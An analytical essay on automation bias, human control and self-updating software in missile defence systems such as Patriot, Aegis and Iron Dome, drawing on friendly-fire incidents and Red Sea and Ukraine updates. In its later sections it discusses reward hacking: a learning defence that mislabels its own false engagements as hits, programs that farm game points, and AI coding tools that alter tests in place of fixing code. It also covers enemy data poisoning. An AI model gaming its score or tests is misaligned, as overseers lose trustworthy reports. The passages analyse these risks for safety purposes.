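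Experiments can measure the bias more directly. In one that Kahn and colleagues cite, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and offered them advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little were more likely to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

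If the same is true of soldiers, a short course could leave operators more prone to automation bias than no course at all, which would fit Hawley's complaint about inadequate training. But the participants were members of the public, and nobody could die if they were wrong. Although the experiment is evidence about how the bias varies with knowledge, we can't use it to estimate how often a trained Patriot crew would approve a false target.

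### Has the human role become nominal?

Bode and Watts argue that human control over air defences has become "meaningless" in some situations. Operators often can't deliberate because the systems are too fast and complex. Each upgrade also tends to leave them slightly less to decide, and governments gradually accept the smaller role as normal. Bode and Watts consider control meaningful only if operators understand how the system chooses targets, understand the situation around them and can question the system's choice. The table applies these conditions to the incidents.

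| Incident | Understanding of the system | Understanding of the situation | Ability to question the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Army had not made known classification problems clear to crews | Battery operating on its own | About a minute, with training to trust the system |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Tactical director overlooked the automatic mode | Believed a ballistic missile was coming | Seconds, after an accidental launch |
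| Iran Air, 1988 | Captain unaware of the new track number | Crew in a gun battle, convinced it faced a fighter | Four minutes, with the correct height on the display |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Not public | Poor cohesion with the carrier's group | Too little challenge from the rest of the crew |
| F-15Es, 2026 | Not public | Forces on edge after a deadly attack | Not public |

The conditions fit the better documented cases well. Lack of time was a serious problem, but probably not the main one. The crew of the *Vincennes* had four minutes, and a single look at the right line on a display might have prevented the disaster. Doubling the time would not have helped, because an officer was reading the wrong aircraft's altitude.

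The decision by the captain of the *Sides* is evidence against the argument. He had the same data and a similar amount of time, and he decided correctly. Bode and Watts could reply that he had a simpler job because his ship didn't have Aegis. He was also not in the middle of the gunboat fight. But his decision shows that a person can make an important contribution when they have a clear view of the situation and are willing to doubt that a contact is hostile.

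We also can't judge from these incidents how often supervision works, because Bode and Watts deliberately studied failures. If crews stopped nine out of ten wrong shots, the public would only hear about the tenth. Armed forces rarely publish how often operators veto a target, so the success rate is unknown.

Calling human control "nominal" seems fair for the F/A-18 in 2003, where the system fired without anyone deciding to shoot, and for a ship's gun that fires within about six seconds of detection. In the Tornado and Iran Air cases, people had real control and used it badly because of problems their organisations could have fixed. More time and better information could therefore help a crew like that of the *Vincennes*, but would do little for an operator who has six seconds.

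### When people err without the machine's help

In January 2020 an Iranian crew operating a Russian-made Tor-M1, a short-range air defence system, shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's forces were expecting an American attack. According to an Iranian commander, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, couldn't reach his superiors for permission and had about ten seconds to decide. The commander had a reason to blame the operator, but Bode and Watts also think the system was probably in manual mode. An airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would probably not have classified it as one. If they are right, the system might not have fired in automatic mode.

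The loss of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, which killed 298 people, is harder to classify. The crew used a single launch vehicle from a Buk air defence system without the radar and command vehicles that normally support it. Bode and Watts think the crew probably didn't know what they were shooting at. Nobody has established publicly which mode the crew used.

People also make mistakes by holding fire. In 1987 the crew of the *Stark* watched the Iraqi jet for an hour before it attacked, and the captain's decision not to engage it contributed to the deaths of 37 sailors. The Navy then gave its commanders more freedom to fire, and a year later the *Vincennes*, operating under the looser rules, shot down an airliner. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire. Each change was a reasonable response to the previous disaster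 but increased the risk of the opposite mistake.

*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a Navy commander at the Naval War College, argues that American policy overestimates both human judgement and the time available for it. It opens with a fictional attack on a destroyer in the South China Sea. The crew has set Aegis to require permission before it fires, as is normal in peacetime, and has less than five seconds between the general alarm and the impact of several supersonic missiles. The story can't show how likely such an attack is, but it illustrates the real problem that a crew may not learn that peacetime is over until the missiles are in the air.

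Hawley criticizes how the Army used automatic mode, but he supports using it against a large ballistic missile attack. Operators who tried to handle every engagement would be overwhelmed. He also worries about supervisors who trust the system too little and keep interfering when it needs to act.

Whether a supervisor does more good than harm can depend on the size of the attack, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a supervisor stops half of the wrong shots, but also blocks 5% of the right ones or delays them until it's too late. In a quiet week, the system targets one friendly jet and one missile. On average, the supervisor saves half a jet and lets through 0.05 missiles, so the benefit far outweighs the harm. In a mass attack, the system targets one friendly jet and 40 missiles. The supervisor still saves half a jet on average but now lets through two missiles, each of which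 could kill far more people than a jet carries. In practice, the supervisor would probably also catch fewer mistakes with 41 tracks to watch.

On this reasoning, the mode the Army used was poorly suited to the 2003 conflict. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks. But Patriot made only 11 engagements in the whole conflict, while large numbers of friendly aircraft were flying nearby.

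### Setting the rules beforehand

As systems make more of the individual decisions, people control them earlier, by deciding where automatic fire is allowed, what kinds of track qualify, how closely a track must match a threat and when the launchers are ready. These settings can matter more than anything an operator does later. If someone had narrowed the rule for anti-radiation missiles before the invasion of Iraq, the software might never have flagged the Tornado as a target. But if a rule is too narrow, the system will ignore a real missile that flies a little slower or at a different angle than expected.

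A ship might allow automatic fire only at tracks within 20 km that are lower than 30 metres and faster than 250 metres per second. A missile flying just above that speed would cover 20 km in about 80 seconds. A drone flying at 50 metres per second would take 400 seconds, so the crew would have time to approve that shot themselves. A friendly jet coming in to land would normally be too slow to qualify, but one making a low, fast pass would qualify, so commanders would have to keep pilots from doing this near the ship.

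Some settings also determine what the supervisor can see. Kahn and colleagues describe a rule that Aegis crews can activate to remove tracks from the display if they look like clutter, such as echoes from bad weather. This gives operators less to sort through, but they can't question a track they can't see, so a mistake in the rule could hide a real drone from them.

Bode and Watts insist that control at the moment of use is decisive and that earlier decisions can't replace it. They have a point, since the people who wrote the rules for Patriot's automatic mode couldn't know that interference would create a false missile near an F/A-18. For aircraft, someone usually has time to check, but people control a ship's gun almost entirely through its settings.

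One way to test a system's settings is to run them on recorded air traffic and count the friendly aircraft the system would have fired at. Suppose the recordings contain 50,000 friendly flights and, under a proposed rule, the system would have fired at five of them, or one in 10,000. If friendly aircraft make 2,000 flights a week through the defended area, the commander should expect the system to fire at one about every five weeks. The commander can then weigh that risk properly when deciding whether to use the rule.

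If the rule engaged none of the 50,000 flights, that would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 50,000. At 2,000 flights a week, that would be roughly one friendly aircraft every eight weeks. The calculation also assumes that wartime flights will resemble the recorded ones, but in war aircraft are damaged, and pilots switch off equipment and fly unplanned routes.

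The controls should make the consequences of an order obvious. Before a launcher went from standby to ready, the console could list every track that the system would then engage and ask the crew to confirm. Such a prompt would take a few seconds and might have saved the F/A-18's pilot in 2003. Settings could also expire after a fixed time or number of shots, so that permission given for one attack would not apply to the next unless the crew renewed it.

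Supervisors need testing as well. Instructors could insert false tracks into exercises without warning and record how often crews refuse to fire. If a crew refused 12 out of 20, the best estimate would be that it catches 60% of mistakes, but with so few trials the true figure could be from about 40% to 80%. The exercises should also include real threats, because a crew could get a perfect score on false tracks by never firing.

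Operators also need information that doesn't come from the system they are checking. A supervisor who sees only Patriot's display can notice that a classification is odd but has little to compare it with. A link to air traffic controllers or a nearby ship could provide a second opinion. The *Vincennes* had a link to the *Sides*, whose crew correctly identified the aircraft just as the *Vincennes* fired. A procedure requiring the two crews to compare their conclusions before either fired would be better still, at least when they had minutes to do it.

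None of this will work if junior staff are afraid to object. Hawley recommends imitating organisations that operate safely under difficult conditions, such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks. Their crews expect things to go wrong and look for small signs of trouble. Even these organisations have to keep working to stay safe. During the deployment in which the *Gettysburg* shot down the F/A-18, its carrier lost another jet when a cable for stopping landing aircraft failed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command blamed poor maintenance and insufficient training, among other things.

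Inquiries should also examine who chose the settings. In 2003 the Army's board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for failing to abort one interceptor within seconds. Other people had decided to use automatic mode with the launchers on standby, and they had days to consider what would happen when someone ordered the launchers to ready status.

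## What does it mean for a missile defence system to improve itself?

People chose the settings that proved dangerous in 2003 and could have revised them. A system that improves itself takes over some of that work. It might only detect that a part has failed, or it might change its rules for selecting targets. The table sets out a five-step scale.

| Step | Missile defence example | What changes | Who decides |
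|---|---|---|---|
| Self-monitoring | Patriot shuts down its transmitter after a major fault | The state of the equipment | Software, under fixed rules |
| Kill assessment | Phalanx judges whether it has destroyed a missile | Whether the defence fires again | Software or the operator, depending on the mode |
| Offline update | Engineers study recorded engagements and revise Aegis | Code, rules or settings | Engineers write the change and officials release it |
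| Automated retraining | Hypothetical: a program retrains a drone classifier every night on the day's images | The learned model | A program makes each version and a human releases or rejects it |
| Online learning | Hypothetical: a battery lowers its estimate of its own kill probability after several misses | Estimates or rules, during service | The system, within limits that people set beforehand |

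Self-monitoring and kill assessment leave the rules as they were.

### Faults and missed shots

Self-monitoring can detect only the problems its designers chose to check for, such as a weak transmitter. It wouldn't have detected the rule that classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, because the software was applying that rule correctly.

Kill assessment starts after the interceptor reaches its target. The software checks for signs that the threat has broken up, slowed down or left its predicted path. If the software finds none, the defence can fire again. Ballistic missiles can be difficult to assess because the wreckage keeps falling along much the same path, and an interceptor can break up the missile's body without destroying the warhead.

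Suppose that each interceptor has a kill probability of 0.7, and that a ship has time for a second shot but takes it only if the first seems to have missed. With perfect kill assessment, the missile gets through 9% of the time. If the software mistakes 30% of misses for kills, the missile gets through about 15% of the time:

$$0.3 \times (0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.3) = 0.153$$

The first 0.3 is the chance that the first interceptor misses. The sum in brackets is the chance that the ship wrongly withholds its second shot plus the chance that it fires and misses again. The opposite error, mistaking a kill for a miss, wastes an interceptor.

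Engineers and learning programs also need accurate records of which shots worked. If the same software misclassified 5% of kills as misses, it would record a success rate of about 76% when the true rate was 70%. The official and congressional figures for Patriot in 1991 differed by much more than that, so engineers who relied on the official ones could easily have left real faults uncorrected.

### Aegis updates from the Red Sea

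Navy Times' *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024) describes how the U.S. Navy used data from its fight with the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. After each engagement, ships and aircraft sent a "storyboard" of events, along with data from their radars, other sensors and combat systems. Specialists from several Navy centres, a Johns Hopkins University laboratory and Lockheed Martin, which makes Aegis, then worked out what could be improved.

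Some of the changes were in how crews worked. Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, whose centre develops the Navy's surface tactics, said that atmospheric conditions in the Red Sea make radar unusually difficult to use. His staff advised ships on how to set up their radars and which threat characteristics, such as speed, to look for. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Red Sea Combat Generates High-Velocity Learning* says the Navy had previously relied on simulations and on exercises in easier conditions off Virginia and southern California. Combat provided information that the Navy couldn't easily have got at home.

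Other changes went into the Aegis software. The Navy and Lockheed Martin had set up a process called Speed to Capability, which lets them release a small change without waiting for the next major version. Marks reported "a significant increase in capability" but wouldn't describe the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether they altered which tracks Aegis treats as threats.

The reported times vary widely because they cover different parts of the work. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance quotes Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, the head of Naval Surface Forces, as saying that retrieving and analysing the data from the first engagement took about 40 days. By January 2025 this took 48 hours, plus a little longer for final checks. According to Aviation Week's *MDA, U.S. Navy Rapidly Updating Aegis Following Middle East Attacks* (2024), fixes took between two weeks and three months to reach the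 fleet, going first to deployed ships and later into the standard versions.

Lockheed Martin (2025) claims in a sponsored article that it and the Navy produced a certified update "in a matter of days" after a need arose, and that crews in the Red Sea installed updates sent over a network. This may well be true of a small change, but the company has an interest in advertising its fastest case. Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025) reports that naval forces used the feedback process 55 times in 15 months, or about once every eight days. That figure includes changes in tactics as well as software, so it doesn't mean Aegis had 55 new versions.

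People in the *Abraham Lincoln* carrier strike group tested software changes before the Navy sent the changes to ships in the Middle East. Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, whose office is responsible for the Navy's combat systems, said in April 2026 that automated testing helps the office judge quickly whether an update is ready for a deployed ship (Taylor, 2026, *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*).

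A system that gets quick fixes can still have problems elsewhere. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reports that tests still raise concerns about software stability in Aegis's display system and main radar.

### Iron Dome and Patriot

Israel was making changes even faster in 2012. Each day during that November's fighting in Gaza, officers gave Rafael, which developed Iron Dome, the last 24 hours of data from the system's computers and military radars. Engineers revised the software overnight and handed it back at the next meeting, according to an interview with one of them relayed in *Iron Dome Has Been Significantly Improved* (Pontz, 2012).

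The engineer said the daily improvements were small but "measurable", though they would have been hard to measure from the interception rate alone. Iron Dome shot down over 400 of 500 threatening rockets in about a week, according to figures the engineer took from Wikipedia because the exact ones were secret. At roughly 70 rockets a day, chance could move the daily rate by up to nine percentage points in either direction. Rafael may have had better measures, such as how closely each interceptor passed its target, but the engineer didn't mention any in the interview.

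Israel still works this way, although not every update is an overnight fix. Moshe Patel, who runs the country's missile defence programme, called for a "closed loop to do very fast adaptations" in CSIS's *Israel’s Missile Defense Engagements Since October 7th* (2024). His organisation studies successful interceptions as well as failures. In 2025 Israel installed a new version of Arrow a week before it attacked Iran, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion*. The ministry reports that defences intercepted 86% of the ballistic missiles Iran fired at Israel in that war, but this figure doesn't measure how much the new version contributed.

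Patriot's updates draw on data from Ukraine, which doesn't write the system's software. Ukraine's air force said in April 2025 that it had given the United States data for improving Patriot against Russia's modernised ballistic missiles, according to Apostrophe's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine provided data to the US* (2025). A Ukrainian lawmaker later said that Ukraine was also sharing information on Russian strikes with American manufacturers to help improve the PAC-3 interceptor, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine shares Russian strike data to help upgrade Patriot PAC-3 missiles* (2026). Lockheed Martin, which makes PAC-3, says it has improved the newest model through software and guidance algorithms without changing the hardware, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine-Tested Software Turns US Patriot Missiles Into Drone and Cruise Missile Killers*.

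These statements don't show how long it takes to turn Ukrainian data into a new version. A major Patriot upgrade can take a long time. The Army assigned 65 soldiers and 135 civilians to a yearlong test of one (Dale 2022, *Air Defenders test newest Patriot Missile upgrades*).

Russia has been changing its missiles too. The War Zone's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* quotes a Ukrainian air force spokesman saying that some missiles now manoeuvre in flight, which makes it harder for Patriot's software to predict where to meet them. The interception rate can therefore fall even when an update improves the software. If Russia changes its missiles every two months and an update takes three months, Patriot's software will usually be at least one change behind.

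### Does any fielded system learn on its own?

Some officials use "real time" to describe changes that people made to equipment during fighting, though the phrase could suggest online learning. In Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*, engineers, analysts and operators made the "real-time adjustments" to Aegis radars. Autonomy Global's *Israel Validates Upgraded David’s Sling Air and Missile Defense System* quotes Patel on "real-time modifications and adaptations" in the 2025 war with Iran, which he credits to his staff.

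A Rafael engineer makes a stronger claim about David's Sling, an Israeli defence against longer-range rockets and missiles. In CTech's *The female force rocketing Israel's David's Sling air defense system*, she calls it "a learning system" and says that parts of it use AI and data from earlier launches to improve performance. She could mean that the system adjusts itself in the field, or that Rafael trains its software on recorded launches and then installs the result. The second seems more likely, because she adds that AI doesn't replace the engineering teams and that they investigate every incident.

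In one of those incidents, in 2018, David's Sling launched two interceptors after wrongly predicting that two missiles from the Syrian civil war would land in Israel. Both missiles landed in Syria. Engineers could use the recorded tracks to correct the prediction offline. A system that learned online would have to detect the error itself and determine how much to change after two examples.

Automated retraining would remove engineers from part of this process. A program would collect recordings, label them, train a new model and test it against a fixed set of past cases. A person would then use the scores to decide whether to release the model. In the Red Sea updates, specialists looked for the problem and proposed a fix, so they could presumably explain what they had changed. Someone approving a retrained model may be accepting millions of changed parameters based on its test results.

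Online learning can be much simpler. Suppose a battery estimates its kill probability as 0.7, based on 14 hits in 20 shots, and then misses five times in a row. If it updates the average, the estimate falls to 14 out of 25, or 0.56. If commanders require a 90% chance of destroying each missile, the battery would now fire three interceptors at each one instead of two. It would make this change without a programmer or operator approving it, though someone would have approved the rule that allowed it.

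Whether a missile defence system improves itself depends on what counts as learning. Many radars automatically raise their detection threshold where recent echoes have been noisy, which is a modest form of online learning under a broad definition. This is very different from a system that revises its own criteria for calling an aircraft hostile.

In the public accounts of Aegis, Iron Dome and Patriot, people make the improvements, and no system rewrites its own firing rules in service. This is only weak evidence that no such system exists. The accounts are about updates, so they might leave out learning in the field, and the details of the changes are mostly secret. A military with such a system would also have a good reason to hide it, since an enemy who knew about it could try to make it learn the wrong behaviour.

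A system that redesigned its own methods or goals would go beyond all five steps. In the assignment problem, online learning might change the estimated kill probability. A system that redesigned its methods could replace the formula, and one that redesigned its goals could assign a hospital a lower value than a radar. To do either in the field, the system would need authority to write, test and install its own software. The Navy currently divides these jobs among its own organisations, a contractor and the ship's crew.

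### Training by human mentors

Feldman and colleagues proposed in 2019 that known individuals, whom they called mentors, should train a weapon's AI for each deployment. They were worried about automation bias. Suppose a large, slow aircraft identifies itself as civilian but seems to be making a hostile approach, and the enemy is known to fake civilian signals. The software could show the operator a ranked list of options. If the best option is usually at the top, a hurried operator will start choosing the top one automatically. Under the proposal, the operator would know who had trained the software and could trace its ranking back to that mentor.

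When a battle is too fast for this, the mentors would work in advance, playing offline war games slowly enough to think, and the model would learn from their decisions. Separate software would look for enemy behaviour close to the limits of what the model had learned. One sign would be the model choosing between several options with very different outcomes. It would be good to give the mentors those situations next.

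This is a form of retraining in which people supply the examples. It could give a model some of the outside knowledge that makes human operators valuable. But the paper doesn't test the idea, and mentors could produce only limited training data. Ten mentors who each judged 30 situations an hour, six hours a day, would make 18,000 judgements in ten days. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, played 29 million games in training. So mentors would probably have to correct a model that had already practised in simulation. This is a reasonable use of them, because people can often spot bad behaviour long before a program does.

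Parts of the proposal resemble later work, though the paper may not have influenced it. The Army's plan for Golden Dome would build software from operators' judgements, although it starts from their routine work at terminals. Israel already runs demanding simulations. Patel told CSIS that he briefed American colleagues on Iran's attack of April 2024 with slides from an exercise held a few weeks earlier, because the two were so similar. Those simulations prepared people and equipment, but similar ones could provide scenarios for mentors.

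Feldman and colleagues' demand for traceability remains unmet in at least one related field. The Space Review argued in 2026 that military space systems should record which version of a model was used for each decision, because models get retrained. It said that methods for doing this exist but nobody requires them. Feldman and colleagues also thought that regulating and prohibiting weaponised AI might be better than building it.

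### AI tools that write the software

AI could also speed up improvement without the fielded system learning anything. Engineers could use AI tools to search recorded engagements for problems, write a correction and generate tests for it. The ship or battery would then receive an ordinary offline update sooner than it otherwise would.

How much sooner depends on how long each step takes. Suppose an update takes 14 days: two to retrieve and analyse the data, four to write the change, seven to test and certify it, and one to install it. (This split is invented, though 14 days matches the fastest fixes that Aviation Week reported.) If AI halved the writing time, the update would take 12 days. Even if writing took no time, the update would take ten. If AI halved the writing time and also cut testing and certification from seven days to three, the update would take eight days, and a 90-day campaign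 would have time for 11 successive updates instead of six.

Most evidence about AI in commercial software development concerns writing code. Companies whose programmers already use AI tools can measure how much code the tools produce or how quickly a feature reaches customers. They can often release a change to a few users first and withdraw it if something breaks. A missile defence system may not face a real attack for months after an update, and its first failure could kill people. A large gain in commercial programming would therefore be weak evidence of an equal gain in fire-control software.

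The evidence from fire control is about testing and installation, and doesn't show that AI wrote any of the code. C4ISRNET's *Navy certifying virtualized Aegis Combat System on its first destroyer* (2023) describes a version of Aegis that can run on an ordinary server instead of specialized hardware. The Navy had completed one update in days and planned to complete another in hours. Taylor reports that Dickinson credits this separation of software from hardware, along with automated testing, for the faster updates of 2026.

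Testing also catches mistakes that would otherwise reach the field. In 2008 the United States adapted Aegis and its SM-3 interceptor in under six weeks to destroy a failing satellite. Grant and Montoya (2020), in *Air and Missile Defense*, report that a laboratory test of the interceptor's final software found an error that would have caused the mission to fail. AI-generated tests might find more errors of this kind, but they would be less useful if the tool that wrote the code also wrote the tests and based both on the same misunderstanding of the task.

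The Army may find it easier to use these tools to connect its equipment. Lieutenant General Frank Lozano said in CSIS's *Strategic Landpower Dialogue* (2026) that supposedly compatible equipment sometimes failed to work together in the field, and that soldiers had to wait while his engineers recoded it to exchange data. AI could help write that code, and engineers could check fairly easily whether a message had arrived intact, which is much simpler than checking whether a new classification rule will recognise every friendly aircraft. Lozano now tells companies with new sensors or AI-enabled fire control to connect their products to the Army's systems in a laboratory before they come to him.

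## What could go wrong when a defence system changes itself?

An update can make a defence system better at hitting missiles but also more likely to shoot down a friendly aircraft. Nobody has publicly described a missile defence system that rewrites its own firing rules in service, so most of the evidence comes from self-driving cars, airliners, laboratory AI programs and Patriot systems, whose software doesn't change itself. Several of the risks also apply to ordinary offline updates, but they get worse when changes are more frequent and fewer people check each one.

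### Test results that stop applying

Suppose commanders want 95% confidence that a defence fires at a harmless aircraft less than once in 10,000 encounters. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of completing n independent trials without a false engagement would be:

$$(1 - 0.0001)^n$$

This falls to 5% at about 30,000 trials, so testers need about that many trials without a false engagement. If one occurs, they need about 47,000 trials, and if two occur, about 63,000. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a more cautious statistical method and also find that each extra failure requires significantly more testing.

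The trials have to be independent, which is hard to achieve. If testers replay 300 recorded flights 100 times each with slightly different radar noise, they have 30,000 runs. But if the software's mistakes depend on the type of flight and not on the noise, they have only about 300 independent trials, which can only show a failure rate below about one in 100. Salako and Zhao find cases where a test without failures gives less confidence than a test with a few, probably because a perfect run can be a sign that the tests keep repeating the same easy case.

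A trial of an earlier software version is evidence about the new one only if the change wouldn't have altered the result. On the strictest view, testers have to start again after each change. At 200 trials a day, 30,000 trials take 150 days. If a new version arrived every eight days, each would get 1,600 trials, enough to show a failure rate below about one in 530.

Testers may be able to count old trials as partial evidence about a changed system. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for only about as much as 120 summer ones, and further winter driving eventually adds almost nothing. The car's software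 stays the same, and they leave software changes to future work. If a defence system has a new classification rule, its old trials may count for even less, because the new rule could contain faults that the old one didn't have.

Many changes leave most of the software alone. Engineers can keep the code that selects targets separate from the rest, and can sometimes prove mathematically that a change doesn't affect it. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends such proofs as a supplement to physical tests. Engineers can also run the old and new versions on the same recordings and concentrate on the cases where the results differ.

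Careful analysis can find faults without thousands of trials. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a neural-network-controlled drone that had passed the required safety checks. Before the drone flew, a team reviewed it, found another 50 safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures.

A system that learns online is harder to test because its software may change again the next day. The Department of Defense notes that test results then give only a "snapshot". If the system can adjust only one number, such as its estimate of its own kill probability, and only within fixed limits, engineers can test it across the whole range in advance. They can't do this for a model that can change millions of parameters.

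The guidebook also describes catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites nearly all of the original training. The risk is greater when everyday conditions don't include rare but important situations. This is a serious problem for missile defence, because a battery might track only airliners for a year and become worse at recognising a missile.

### Shots that nobody can grade

A learning system needs data on which of its decisions were right, but missile defences provide little of it. In the 2003 Iraq war, American forces fired four of the new PAC-3 interceptors at two ballistic missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Both missiles were destroyed, but two successes are too few for a program to learn much from.

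A longer campaign doesn't necessarily produce good records. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the Army had not collected the data needed to establish how well Patriot performed in 1991. About 9% of launches produced strong evidence of a kill, such as a disabled Scud with Patriot fragments in it. Another 16% of engagements produced weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that the interceptor had come close. Patriot may have destroyed other Scuds without leaving good evidence, so the 9% is not a success rate. GAO also told Congress that Patriot's project manager had claimed success against 70% of the Scuds, but that the two main documents behind this claim didn't support it.

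False engagements are even harder to learn from, because a defence system can record them as successes. According to the UK government's summary of its inquiry, the Tornado that Patriot shot down in 2003 had met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. By those criteria, the software had classified the target correctly and the interceptor had destroyed it. The system could not detect that two friendly airmen had been killed, so people had to supply that information.

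Suppose a defence system fires at 18 missiles and two friendly drones, and destroys 14 of the missiles and both drones. If it records everything it destroys as a missile, it logs 16 successes in 20 shots. The log then contains two friendly drones labelled as missiles, and a model trained on it may be more likely to fire at the next friendly drone.

A defence program that learns only from detected errors will tend to fire more readily. If it wrongly holds fire, the resulting explosion makes the error obvious, but if it wrongly fires, it destroys the object that could have shown the mistake.

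When a system shoots down a crewed aircraft, investigators usually learn quickly what it hit because someone reports the plane missing. They can also compare the engagement with flight plans, air traffic recordings and wreckage. A small drone that falls into the sea is harder to identify. Engineers could label such results "unknown" and leave them out of the training data. This would avoid training the model on wrong labels, but would leave even fewer examples.

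### Scoring the wrong thing

A program that learns from a score will do whatever raises the score. Suppose every interceptor hits, and a defence gains one point for destroying a missile and loses k points for destroying a friendly aircraft. If p is the probability that a track is a missile, firing raises the expected score whenever:

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With no penalty for shooting down an aircraft, the program should fire at anything that might be a missile. With a penalty of one point, it should fire only if the chance of a missile is above 50%, and with a penalty of 99 points, only if it is above 99%. The simulated drone defence that Palmas trained had no such penalty, but a defence in real airspace would need one. Setting the penalty means deciding how many missiles to let through to save one aircraft, and the right number depends on what the missiles carry.

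A program that grades its own results can undo a well-chosen penalty. Suppose it gains one point for a hit and loses 99 for a false engagement, but records 90% of its false engagements as hits. It then loses only nine points per false engagement on average (a 10% chance of losing 99 and a 90% chance of gaining one), and its threshold for firing drops from 99% to 90% certainty that the target is hostile. The program would now fire at a track with a 5% chance of being a friendly aircraft, and would record most of the resulting mistakes as hits.

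A program scored on the percentage of its shots that hit could raise its score by not firing at missiles that are hard to intercept.

AI researchers call this reward hacking, and they have seen it many times. Programs trained to play games have found ways to collect points endlessly without finishing the game. More recently, AI coding tools have sometimes altered the tests their code had to pass instead of fixing the code. Those programs had many possible actions, whereas a model that only recommends whether to fire has far fewer ways to cheat. But a small shift in a threshold is enough to make it recommend firing too readily.

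The best safeguard is independent testing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) directs testers to keep a set of test data that they don't share with developers. This works well for occasional updates, but the results become less reliable as more versions are tested on the same data. Suppose a program retrains a classifier every night for 100 nights, and every version has a true error rate of 5%. On a test with 1,000 cases, the luckiest version could have a measured error rate of about 3.3% if the versions' errors were unrelated. Someone who released that version because of its result would wrongly think it was much better than the rest. The manual calls for the independent data to grow over time, which would help because the chosen version would have to pass new cases.

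### Data that an enemy supplies

A missile defence system learns about attacks mainly from its attackers, who decide what to fire, when and how often. This gives them control over much of what the system could learn. An enemy that understood this could behave in a way that taught the system something false.

Data poisoning means manipulating the data that a model learns from, and a defence is more vulnerable to it when data is scarce. If an enemy can influence five records out of 20, it controls a quarter of the system's training data on attacks. The same five records would hardly matter if there were 20,000.

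Feldman and colleagues argue that a more adaptable classifier is also easier to manipulate. An enemy could flood it with false alarms about harmless objects and make dangerous ones harder to detect. Their argument is based on research into defences against computer attacks, where an attacker can try thousands of times at little cost. Someone testing a missile defence has to fly real objects towards it and may learn little about how it responded. The danger is therefore probably smaller for missile defence, but cheap drones reduce the cost of each attempt.

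Fixed software is also vulnerable, because an enemy who finds a gap in it can keep using that gap until someone issues an update. Feldman and colleagues are especially worried about many systems relying on one model, since a single weakness would then affect them all. They recommend using several different models and regularly rebuilding them, so that an enemy who captures one can't be sure how the next will behave. This is good advice, but testing five different models could require five sets of 30,000 trials.

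People who review the data before each offline update can look for suspicious patterns and compare them with intelligence about the enemy. They won't catch everything, but an enemy would have to fool both the software and the reviewers. A system that learns online lacks this check unless someone limits how far it can change before a review. The Department of Defense's manual also requires testers to try data poisoning as part of realistic tests of how well a system survives attack.

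### Operators who learned the old version

Even an improvement can cause trouble if operators don't know about it. Suppose a crew has learned that nine out of ten missile alarms during sandstorms are false, so it waits for a second radar to confirm them. After an update, nine out of ten of these alarms are real. If the crew keeps waiting, it could lose its chance to stop those missiles.

Two airliner crashes show how serious this can be. Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 Max to help keep the aircraft stable, but didn't explain the change well to pilots. One 737 Max crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Kahn and colleagues report that on both flights, and on a third that narrowly avoided a crash, the pilots didn't respond as Boeing had assumed they would.

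Tesla also changed its cars' behaviour after selling them. In December 2023 it recalled two million cars and sent them a software update with more warnings for inattentive drivers. Drivers received no training, only a written summary that they could ignore.

Engineers wrote both of those changes and could have explained them fully, but there may be nobody who can fully explain a change that a system has learned. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then teaches itself to avoid brown surfaces. People might barely notice the difference until the vehicle had to cross a brown field.

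Crews could learn how a new version behaves by studying cases where its decisions differ from the old version's. If the two versions make different decisions on 40 recorded tracks, instructors could turn those tracks into a short simulator exercise, even when nobody can explain the differences. But this training takes time, so a defence should not change itself more often than its crews can retrain, as it would if it changed every night.

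### Systems that adapt to each other

Two adaptive defences could cause problems together that neither would cause alone. Suppose two batteries protect the same city. The first is better placed and destroys most of the easy targets, leaving the second with the difficult ones, which it often misses. Like the battery in the earlier example of online learning, the second battery lowers its estimate of its kill probability and starts firing three interceptors at each missile instead of two. Its 32 interceptors are then enough for ten missiles instead of 16.

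The second battery's estimate may be accurate for the targets it has been facing. But if the first battery runs out of interceptors, the easy targets reach the second, which wastes interceptors on them until its estimate recovers. Engineers who tested each battery separately would probably miss this problem.

The two batteries could avoid it by sharing their data and recording how difficult each shot was. Engineers could also test them together, though the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten systems, each running one of three versions, can be combined in 59,049 ways. Releasing the same version to every battery at once would remove that problem, but any fault would then affect them all.

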